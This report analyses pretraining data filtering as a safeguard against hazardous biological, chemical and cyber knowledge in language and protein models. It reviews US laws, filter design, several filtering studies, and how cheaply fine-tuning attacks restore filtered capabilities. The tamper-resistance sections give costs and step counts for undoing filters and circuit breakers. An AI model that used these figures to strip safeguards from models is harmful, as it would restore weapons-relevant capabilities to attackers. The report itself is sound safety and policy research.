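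However, a company must follow its own framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company writes that it removes CBRN material from its pretraining data, it is legally required to do so. It can drop the promise later by publishing a revised framework and its reasons within 30 days of the change. The law may also make companies more cautious about what they promise, since a company that never promised to filter its data can't be penalized for breaking that promise.

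The California law's definition of catastrophic risk would make it harder to read a screening duty into the law. Similar to the idea of uplift, the definition excludes information that a model outputs if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model. A developer could argue that a model that only repeats an open-access paper creates no catastrophic risk, so there is no reason to remove the paper from the training data. The argument is much weaker if the model combines a hundred such papers into a workable plan.

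A separate California law, Assembly Bill 2013, is closer to the EU's public summary requirement. Developers of generative AI must publish a high-level description of their training data, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data and why. A developer that had filtered out weapons research would have to disclose the filtering and its purpose, but the law doesn't require developers to filter.

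New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to Senate Bill 53. Large developers must publish their safety measures and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't require them to screen training data either.

Two other California bills concern who checks AI companies. As introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in civil lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither bill set a standard for training data, so a certifier or auditor would have had to find one elsewhere.

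### Federal proposals and guidance

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act were still proposals in early October 2026. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't require companies to screen their data.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, has also drafted guidance on managing the misuse of AI models. The guidance is advisory, but California law could give such guidance some legal force. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. If filtering for hazardous capabilities became part of a recognised standard, a developer would have to address it publicly, and any commitments it made would then be enforceable.

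## How does a filter find hazardous text, and what harmless text does it remove?

Hazardous documents are probably so rare in pretraining data that even an accurate filter would remove many more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Much of the debate about filtering is over which harmless documents a filter removes and how much their loss matters.

### From keyword lists to expert review

The check that needs the least computing power is a keyword list, which might include the names of nerve agents and the chemicals used to make them. Software can run it over billions of documents. Measuring how densely the listed terms occur helps, because a history of the First World War that mentions mustard gas once should score lower than instructions for making the gas. Chen and colleagues scored documents this way as one of the methods in their filtering study at Anthropic. But a keyword list doesn't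 account for context, and an author can get past it by using a code name or another language.

A classifier learns from examples that people or other models have labelled hazardous or harmless. The simplest kind uses only words and pairs of words. A small language model can use the surrounding sentences, but takes orders of magnitude more computation to run. Chen and colleagues also specialised one model in hazardous text and compared its predictions with those of an ordinary model. A document probably resembled the hazardous text if the specialised model predicted its words much better than the ordinary model did.

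A language-model judge is a large general-purpose model that checks each document against a written policy. The developer can change the definition of "hazardous" by editing the policy, without further training. However, running a large model on the entire corpus would be expensive.

Human experts are probably the most reliable judges, but they are too slow to read everything. At five minutes per document, one expert would need more than 400,000 working years to review 10 billion documents. Experts are more useful for writing the policy, labelling examples and settling borderline cases. Whoever does this work also needs good security, because an attacker who stole the correctly flagged documents would have a collection of hazardous text.

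Developers can chain these checks, running the cheapest first. A keyword list or small classifier screens the whole corpus, a judge screens only what the first check flagged, and experts review a sample or the hardest cases. If the first check flags 1% of the corpus, the judge has 99% less text to process. The later checks can't catch a hazardous document that the first one missed, so it makes sense to set the early checks for high recall and leave precision to the later ones.

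### Why most of the flagged documents are harmless

If 1 in 100,000 documents in a hypothetical corpus of 10 billion is hazardous, the corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents would catch 95,000 hazardous documents and flag about 100 million harmless ones. Fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged documents would be hazardous.

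Suppose a second check with the same error rates re-examines everything the first one flagged, and the developer removes only what both flag. If the two checks' errors are independent, the developer removes 90,250 hazardous documents and about 1 million harmless ones. This leaves 9,750 hazardous documents in the corpus, up from 5,000 with a single check. The developer could instead run both checks on every document and remove whatever either one flags. That would miss very little hazardous text but remove twice as much harmless text as a single check.

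| Hypothetical filter | Hazardous documents removed | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95,000 | 5,000 | About 100 million |
| Two checks, both must flag | 90,250 | 9,750 | About 1 million |
| Two checks, either may flag | 99,750 | 250 | About 199 million |

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic, because both checks could easily flag a harmless paper on how a dangerous virus enters cells, and for the same reason. If the two checks made exactly the same mistakes, the second would not prevent the removal of any of the 100 million harmless documents. A real chain would probably fall somewhere between independent and identical errors.

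A million documents is only 0.01% of this corpus, but a filter's mistakes cluster around the subject it targets. If the corpus held 10 million documents on microbiology and nearly all the mistakes were among them, the model would lose about a tenth of its training text on the subject. Expert review could restore some of these documents, but one expert would need about 45 working years to read everything that both checks flagged, at five minutes per document.

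The cut-off score, or threshold, determines how many errors of each kind a filter makes. Suppose a strict cut-off in the same corpus catches 80% of the hazardous documents and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 10 million. Lowering it until the filter catches 95% and flags 1% would remove another 15,000 hazardous documents and another 90 million harmless ones, or 6,000 harmless documents for each extra hazardous one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a model could learn from those 15,000 hazardous documents, which the classifier's score doesn't measure.

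Researchers often summarise a classifier's accuracy with its F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). A perfect classifier scores 1. The score depends heavily on the share of test documents that are hazardous. The hypothetical single check would score about 0.97 on a test set that is half hazardous, but about 0.002 on the corpus of 10 billion documents. A regulator who sees a high F1 score should therefore ask what share of the test set was hazardous.

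### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a filter could remove CBRN knowledge from a model without making it worse at other things. They had no labelled documents to compare their classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

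On these synthetic documents, the most accurate method was a judge that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful CBRN content. Its F1 score was 0.96, but it was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the researchers used a classifier fine-tuned from a much smaller model, which scored 0.94. They also tried extending the classifier with the keyword list as a parallel check and, separately, with the judge as a second step.

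They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one model in each pair on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The researchers topped up the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. Any difference between the two was therefore unlikely to come from the filtered model having less training data.

The chain with the judge did worst. A model trained on the data it filtered did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones they used to compare the methods, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt. Much better judges now exist, but the result is still a good reason to test a whole chain by training a model on its output. Adding the keyword list made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier already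 caught most of the same documents.

Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative reduction that the study reports. At the same cut-off, the researchers found no significant drop in general academic knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose or code. The results for mathematics were noisier, and filtering helped at some cut-offs and hurt at others. When they filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology.

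The effect is real but modest. The unfiltered model did only slightly better than guessing, so the filter had little measurable knowledge to remove, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that margin. The researchers tried several cut-offs and highlighted one, which may slightly overstate the effect. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched the material they wanted to remove. This is reassuring about the classifier's precision, but it doesn't show how much hazardous text the classifier missed.

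### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter can remove individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and the independent researcher Alec Radford take this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. One of their sample documents praises a water-saving hydroponic farm and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter would have to keep or remove the whole page, but a token filter could remove only the few words about disease.

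In one study, researchers tested two kinds of token filtering on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trained on educational web pages. The models were too small to show real weapons capabilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. In "loss masking", the model still reads the medical words, but training doesn't adjust it towards predicting them. "Removal" does the same and also replaces the words with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

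Because labelling individual words by hand would be very laborious, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the internal activity of an existing language model into features that researchers can describe in words. They found 600 features connected with medicine and labelled a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the labels to neighbouring words, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter".

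A classifier with 224 million parameters, trained on these labels, had an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for a larger off-the-shelf model. According to the paper, running such a classifier takes a small fraction of the computing power used for pretraining. The fraction should shrink for larger models, since they take more computation to train while the classifier uses the same amount per word.

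At the largest size, the model trained with token removal was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods lowered scores on two medical exams to roughly the level of guessing. Scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight fall in biology with token filtering. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge.

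The filtered models also gave much worse answers to ordinary health questions. Token filtering made correct answers 10 times rarer according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times rarer according to a figure caption. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause, while a model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media.

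The advantage over document filtering comes from the fact that medical and harmless text are mixed together within documents. About 77% of the documents contained some medical words. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half the words in those were not medical. Removing them therefore discarded a lot of harmless text but left in the medical remarks in unflagged documents.

When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer everything else, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in other refusals.

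When the researchers added errors to an accurate classifier's labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. With a large enough model, they could compensate by lowering the cut-off to remove more text, but this made the models worse at everything. Filtering was also roughly ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, so a rule that covered only the later stages of pretraining would lose most of the benefit.

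These results are strong for a method that takes little compute, but medicine is easier to filter than weapons knowledge in one respect. Medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary, and the researchers could remove nearly all of it. A weapons filter would have to separate a few dangerous passages from the legitimate science around them.

### Who bears the cost of false positives

Biologists and doctors would probably lose the most from a CBRN filter. The toxin that causes botulism, for example, is both a cause of food poisoning and a potential weapon. If a filter removed most writing about botulism, a model would give worse answers to doctors asking about symptoms and treatment, and to food companies asking how to stop the bacteria from growing. Vaccine researchers would have a similar problem with the viruses that worry governments most.

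A filter for cyberattack knowledge could easily flag text that defenders learn from, such as vulnerability notices, analyses of malicious software, and sample attacks that show whether a system is exposed. If the filter removed this text, a well-funded attacker might be able to train it back into an open-weight model, but a hospital's IT department probably couldn't. A broad filter could therefore leave some defenders worse off than their attackers.

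Filters may remove more harmless text from some languages and groups than from others. A classifier trained mostly on English might miss hazardous text in Amharic, or flag harmless Amharic text in bulk, and a developer with no Amharic-speaking reviewers might not notice either mistake. A weapons keyword list could also flag farming advice about anthrax, which is a livestock disease in parts of Africa and Asia, or about common pesticides that are chemically related to nerve agents.

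When Google researchers built C4, a large corpus of web text, in 2019, they dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited the corpus in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and found that the list had disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups. Rathi and Radford cite the audit to make a related point, that removing whole documents takes out too much because unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless ones.

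False positives also harm the developer, which loses training data and may end up with a less useful product. But if the law penalised it only for missing hazardous documents, it would have good reason to lower the cut-off and accept more false positives. People who lost useful answers could not easily find out why. A mandate could reduce this problem by requiring developers to measure how their filters affect a model's harmless abilities, especially in subjects closest to the hazardous ones.

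### How precise can a filter be?

Supporters of filtering can cite Chen and colleagues, who found no significant drop in harmless abilities, and Rathi and Radford, who removed medical knowledge without much harm to knowledge of biology. Sceptics can argue that a narrow filter achieves little, because a model can work out much of the missing material from general chemistry and biology. They can add that a filter broad enough to prevent this would remove much of the science that makes the model useful.

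The evidence so far fits the sceptics' argument fairly well. Chen and colleagues aimed at a narrow target and got a small effect, while Rathi and Radford got a very large effect by removing most of a subject. The trade-off also appears in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of only 44% at 98% recall, and that using it meant removing over 8% of the training data.

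Precise filtering may still be possible. The studies used different models, filters and tests, any of which may help explain why one found a small effect and another a large one. Rathi and Radford also found that more accurate classifiers made better filters, so filters can probably be improved. But separating a dangerous virology experiment from a routine one is harder than separating medicine from physics, and there is much less evidence that filters can do it.

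Chen and colleagues tested harmless chemistry and biology knowledge with questions from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exams at roughly school to university level. A filter could remove a good deal of specialist knowledge, which a virologist might miss immediately, without affecting those scores. "No significant drop" on this kind of test is therefore weak evidence about how the filter affects researchers.

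Protein data is easier to sort than text because databases record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) could therefore select viral proteins by taxonomy in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Web pages have no equivalent label for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford's classifier could miss an influential passage that doesn't look medical, so they suggest estimating each passage's influence on a capability directly.

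Training data may also become harder to label for the most advanced models. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with help from existing models far more capable than the small ones they were training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. It may not need one to recognise a nerve-agent recipe, but it might need one to spot an obscure result that would help a much more capable model design a weapon.

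### Confining knowledge to a removable part of the model

A developer may be able to avoid some of this trade-off by keeping the hazardous text in the training data and controlling where the model stores what it learns from that text. Normally, each piece of text can change weights throughout the model. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, introduced a way to block some of those changes, so that selected text trains only a chosen part of the model, which the developer can later delete.

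The labels don't have to be complete, which matters because no screen will find every document relevant to hazardous knowledge. In one experiment, researchers tied only the word "California" to one part of a model's internal activity, and many other words connected with California became associated with the same part.

Shilov and colleagues developed the method further. They reserve a small part of each layer for the hazardous subject and sort the training text into three groups. Text labelled hazardous updates only the reserved part. They switch the reserved part off for some of the harmless text, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. The remaining text, which may include hazardous documents the screen missed, trains the whole model. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

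The first test used a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the hazardous subject. In one run, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part of the model, it performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. An ordinary filter would have left all 144 million unlabelled tokens in the training data, and the model would have learned Spanish from them as usual.

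This is probably because, once the labelled examples have taught the reserved part some Spanish, the model relies on that part to predict other Spanish text, so the unlabelled examples mostly change that part's weights. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the size of the changes, although it was clearer in the reserved part than in the rest of the model.

They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a narrow filter that removed only biology articles and a broad one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and it kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the model with the broad filter. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. Wikipedia biology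 is a much larger and more obvious category than weapons knowledge, and the models were tiny by current standards, so the result is better evidence that the method can work at all than that it would work in a commercial model.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method called GRAM on models of up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds small modules to every layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject's modules learn mainly from text on that subject. The developer can keep or delete each subject's set separately, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

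In the main comparison, which used 800-million-parameter models, deleting a module removed the subject nearly as well as never training on it, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. GRAM produced the five versions being compared in one training run, where filtering would have needed five. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, GRAM removed the targeted knowledge better than filtering did, because the filter had let through all the unlabelled hazardous text.

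A developer could use this to offer one version to the public and another to vetted users. For example, an approved vaccine laboratory could get a model with the virology module, while everyone else got the same model without it. The laboratory would then have access to much of the harmless material that the filter wrongly flagged, though a doctor or student without approval would not. The developer would also have to decide who qualifies and protect the complete model from theft. To release the weights publicly, it would have to delete the hazardous modules first.

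Simpler methods can produce two versions. Roland and colleagues also tested LoRA, an established method for training a small add-on to an existing model. Using LoRA to add the dual-use subjects back to a filtered model worked about as well as GRAM in most of their tests, but worse when they switched on several add-ons at once or left half of the data unlabelled. Rathi and Radford likewise suggest that a company could train a filtered model for the public, then train a copy on the missing material for trusted users.

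Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any of its commercial models and says it may never do so. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out real tasks. Roland and colleagues also point out that larger models still did better than smaller ones on the removed subjects, even though they fell further behind models of the same size trained on everything. A big enough model might therefore still be dangerous with the module deleted.

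GRAM still depends on screening, because the developer has to label at least some of the hazardous text. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, but a real screen would tend to miss the same kinds of document, such as papers in a language its classifier handles badly. They leave open how well GRAM would work with such errors.

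## How much capability does filtering remove, and how easily does it return?

In the most thorough test on language models, filtering removed between about half and nearly all of the measurable knowledge of a hazardous subject, with little other detectable loss. The knowledge was also much harder to restore than knowledge that developers had suppressed after training. But for the models tested so far, the computing needed to undo a filter costs about $100 or less, so filtering protects mainly against attackers who lack the right data or skills.

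### What the Deep Ignorance filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, drawn from about 410 million documents, and then 50 billion tokens of annealing text with a larger share of scientific writing. The researchers wanted to remove the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, the weapons-related test that Chen and colleagues also used.

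Both filters first flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from papers on biothreat-related subjects. The 44% precision that Shilov and colleagues cite is for this list alone, before any classifier. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but passed the flagged annealing documents to a classifier, which reduced the share removed at that stage to 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

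Filtering added only 0.83% to the computing used for training, even with the classifier running at both stages. O'Brien and colleagues expect that the share may fall for larger models.

Measuring the effect was harder, because always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. The other is a "cloze" test, which shows the model the question without the choices and checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability.

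| Model | Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | Biothreat proxy, cloze | General tests, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

On the multiple-choice test, the filters removed 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. On the cloze test, they removed at least 84%, and the strong filter left no measurable margin. The filtered models may still be picking up clues from the answer choices, which would explain why they do better on the multiple-choice test. On both tests, the reduction is larger than the one-third reduction in Anthropic's experiment.

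The weakly filtered model's higher general score probably doesn't mean filtering improves a model. Nearly all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and scores on the other three tests hardly changed. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points when the researchers trained two models further on multiple-choice questions, so the test seems sensitive to small changes in training. The researchers added this training to check whether the filter had merely removed examples of the question format. It raised both models' biothreat scores by about two points, and the gap between them remained.

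O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text did so little damage, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common concern than filtering too much. Their evidence for this is weaker than it appears. As in Anthropic's study, the test of harmless biology stopped at college level, so it could miss losses of specialist knowledge. It also excluded virology and medical genetics, because those subjects overlapped with the material being filtered out. The researchers also released a model trained with a much narrower filter, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, but they left it out of their main tests. Including it would have helped show whether a filter can be both precise and effective.

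### How well the filtered models resisted further training

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to restore a capability that a safeguard removed. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which developers apply after training to disrupt a model's internal processing of a hazardous subject. Before any tampering, the two worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice test and filtering slightly better on the cloze test.

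The differences appeared when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biothreat scores didn't change. Many businesses adapt models to their own documents, so a safeguard ought to survive this kind of harmless training.

The researchers then trained the models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps (each adjusts the weights once) and about 300 million tokens. The papers came from the same collection as the test questions, which made this a demanding test. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training. The filtered models also improved, but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, so filtering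 lasted more than ten times as long.

The researchers call this resistance rather than robustness because they don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. Their attacks also show only the minimum an attacker could achieve, since someone else might find a better method.

Filtering seems to work this well only for knowledge. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and other harmful text, and some of their models became easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with virology, and that those facts come from a small subset of documents. It needs no special facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, a mandate aimed at weapons knowledge is more likely to work than one aimed at bad behaviour in general.

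### What a filtered model can do with information in its prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biothreat-related papers, then gave the models each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the questions alone, but when given the abstracts they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

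This was an easy version of the task because every model received the right passage. A real search can return irrelevant or contradictory pages, and a model that knows little about the subject may be worse at telling which to trust. Still, the result means a developer can't treat a filtered model as safe once it has a search tool.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped, since the combined model did badly even when its prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplying the abstracts. Filtering plus circuit breaking is therefore more useful to a company that keeps its weights private. Such a company could also benefit from the model's ability to learn from its prompt, by giving only vetted scientists access to a version connected to a database of dual-use papers.

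The researchers also tried teaching the models false information, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the biothreat papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with radical changes. Mixing these documents into the annealing data did not improve on filtering alone. The models learned slightly more slowly when later trained on real papers, at least as measured by the multiple-choice test, but on other measures the false documents were more likely to raise biothreat scores than to lower them.

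O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false biology made the models better at spotting plausible answers. They also think rewriting papers one at a time did not give the models a coherent set of false beliefs. A better-designed set of false documents might work, but a regulator has no reason to require this method now.

### The same experiment on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models in October 2026. These models learn from strings of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use them to predict how a protein will fold or how a mutation will affect it. Developers usually release the weights, and an attacker might use one to help design a more dangerous virus.

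The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 49 million proteins. They tried four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The next removed proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote (animals, plants, fungi and others), or 0.26%. The third removed all viral proteins, or 0.88%. The widest also removed similar proteins from other organisms, for a total of 4.77%.

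The first two results in the table compare an unfiltered model with one trained without any viral proteins. The "loss" is the increase in the model's error when it predicts a hidden amino acid in a viral protein. At 3 billion parameters, a loss of 0.173 means the filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability. The next column shows the change in how well the model ranks mutations in viral proteins by their measured effects, where a perfect ranking scores 1. The last column shows the cost of the computing needed to restore amino-acid prediction after the widest filter. Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar figure for the largest model, and the other figures come from applying the same prices to their computing estimates.

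| Parameters | Loss on viral proteins | Change in ranking viral mutations | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 (not significant) | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 (not significant) | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 (not significant) | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | $47 to $79 |

On non-viral proteins, the error changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, a cleaner separation than anyone has shown for text. The labels on protein data probably help, and these models also seem to learn little about other proteins from viral ones.

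However, the loss on viral proteins was very uneven across families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in the largest model (counting only families with at least 20 test sequences). They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made the model worse at ranking mutations. For the family that includes influenza, the change was just −0.018 across nine sets of laboratory measurements.

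The likely explanation is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had more capability to remove there. A regulator who saw only the average might conclude that the filter had made the model worse at predicting influenza mutations, when it had hardly changed that ability.

Wider filters removed more capability, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter excluded 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest and caused about 1.6 times the loss of capability. The narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed. A rule based on a list of dangerous families would therefore do little to reduce capability on a family missing from the list.

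Training the filtered models on the missing viral proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. It also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with the gain.

Training on permitted data also restored some of the lost capability. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed clearly ahead. Still, legitimate training in a neighbouring science might undo the effects of filtering even if training on Wikipedia does not.

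The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. The model family they chose is also relatively weak on viral proteins. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when training stopped, so a full-length run would probably have shown a larger effect.

### Evo 2 and ESM3

Developers have already released biological models trained without some viral data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA and RNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues report that ESM3's developers found this version substantially worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations, with little loss on other proteins.

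Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well Evo 2's data exclusion holds up. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version on some human viruses and tested it on related ones they had held back. When the held-back virus was a different species in the same genus (a group of closely related species), less than one hour of training on a single advanced chip was enough for the model to predict its genome as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. That costs about $3 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

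Training on one genus helped much less with another. In one virus family, the error measure on the held-back genus fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless sequences. In another family, it didn't fall significantly, even after much longer training. This fits the protein results, where models also depended on data from the family being tested. Excluding a single dangerous species is probably futile if its close relatives remain in the data, but excluding a whole group of related species may achieve more.

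Longer training on viral genomes also raised Evo 2's score for ranking viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of an unfiltered protein model. The training took 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116 at the same price per chip-hour.

Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 had some of the ability even without retraining. They fitted a simple statistical tool to its internal activity and could predict the effects of viral mutations about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data. Maiwald and colleagues also examined their models' internal activity, but found that filtering had made it less useful for predicting the structure of viral proteins. The two groups studied different models and tasks. Wei and colleagues also had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2, so it is hard to say how much ability the filtering had removed.

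In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 on the viral genomes that had been excluded from its original training data, which improved some of its dual-use capabilities. But here too, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so the improvement might be a full recovery or only a small part of one.

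### Why a resistant filter can still be cheap to undo

O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering is the most tamper-resistant safeguard they tested, while Maiwald and colleagues concluded that it is not durable. Both can be right, because the first conclusion is relative to other safeguards and the second is relative to an attacker's budget. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100. A single run of the 10,000-step attack takes about 10 chip-hours, or about $50. At that price per step, removing a safeguard that fails after several hundred steps costs a dollar or two. Filtering therefore costs at least ten times as much to remove, though the total is still small.

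The $50 estimate covers only a partial recovery, because the filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one when the attack ended. A full recovery would take more training and perhaps more data. But O'Brien and colleagues say that a few thousand extra steps would add very little to the cost, so $50 is probably not far off for the computing alone.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable data, which may be the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of 24,453 papers selected by experts. The team that built the WMDP collections and tests reported spending more than $200,000 on them. O'Brien and colleagues think that gathering good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, plus a lot of expert time, which would be hundreds of times the cost of the computing. Dangerous material could be even harder to assemble than these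 fairly harmless papers, although nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

Collecting the data is hardly an obstacle for protein models. Most of the relevant sequences are in public, labelled databases, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. Their $80 may therefore be close to the full cost of restoring a protein model's filtered capabilities, while $50 may be a tiny fraction of the full cost for a language model. Because the sequences are so easy to get, controls on access to biological data may be more effective for protein models than filtering alone.

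The other obstacle is skill, since some people who might want to misuse a model can't fine-tune one. But longer training takes hardly any more skill, because anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage 10,000.

Filtering therefore seems most useful against people with little expertise and no ready-made dataset. An expert who could pick out thousands of relevant papers might not need much help from the model. This is a fairly good argument for filtering, but it has two weaknesses.

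Only one capable person has to restore the hazardous knowledge that filtering removed from an open-weight model. That person could then publish the restored model, as people have already done with open-weight models whose refusals they removed, and its users would need neither the data nor the skill to restore the knowledge themselves. The Deep Ignorance filters removed documents from a public web corpus, so an attacker would have to find and sort existing material rather than discover anything new. AI models are already good at sorting text, and O'Brien and colleagues used one to help label their own data, so assembling a dataset could easily come to require less work.

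### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Filtering has had a greater effect on larger models in every study that has compared model sizes. Rathi and Radford found this in language models, as did Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models. The reason seems to be that filtered models improve more slowly at the hazardous subject as they get larger than unfiltered models do. From the smallest protein model to the largest, the score for ranking viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins.

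But the larger filtered models still did better on the removed subject than the smaller ones, as in Roland and colleagues' tests. A regulator who cares about absolute danger therefore needs to know the filtered model's score as well as the gap.

The studies disagree about how recovery changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more data to recover because they had so much more to regain. They had expected the opposite, since larger models learn more from each step. Recovery took a growing share of the original training data as the models grew, which contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford on language models. It isn't clear whether the difference comes from the kind of model, the kind of data or the way each team measured recovery.

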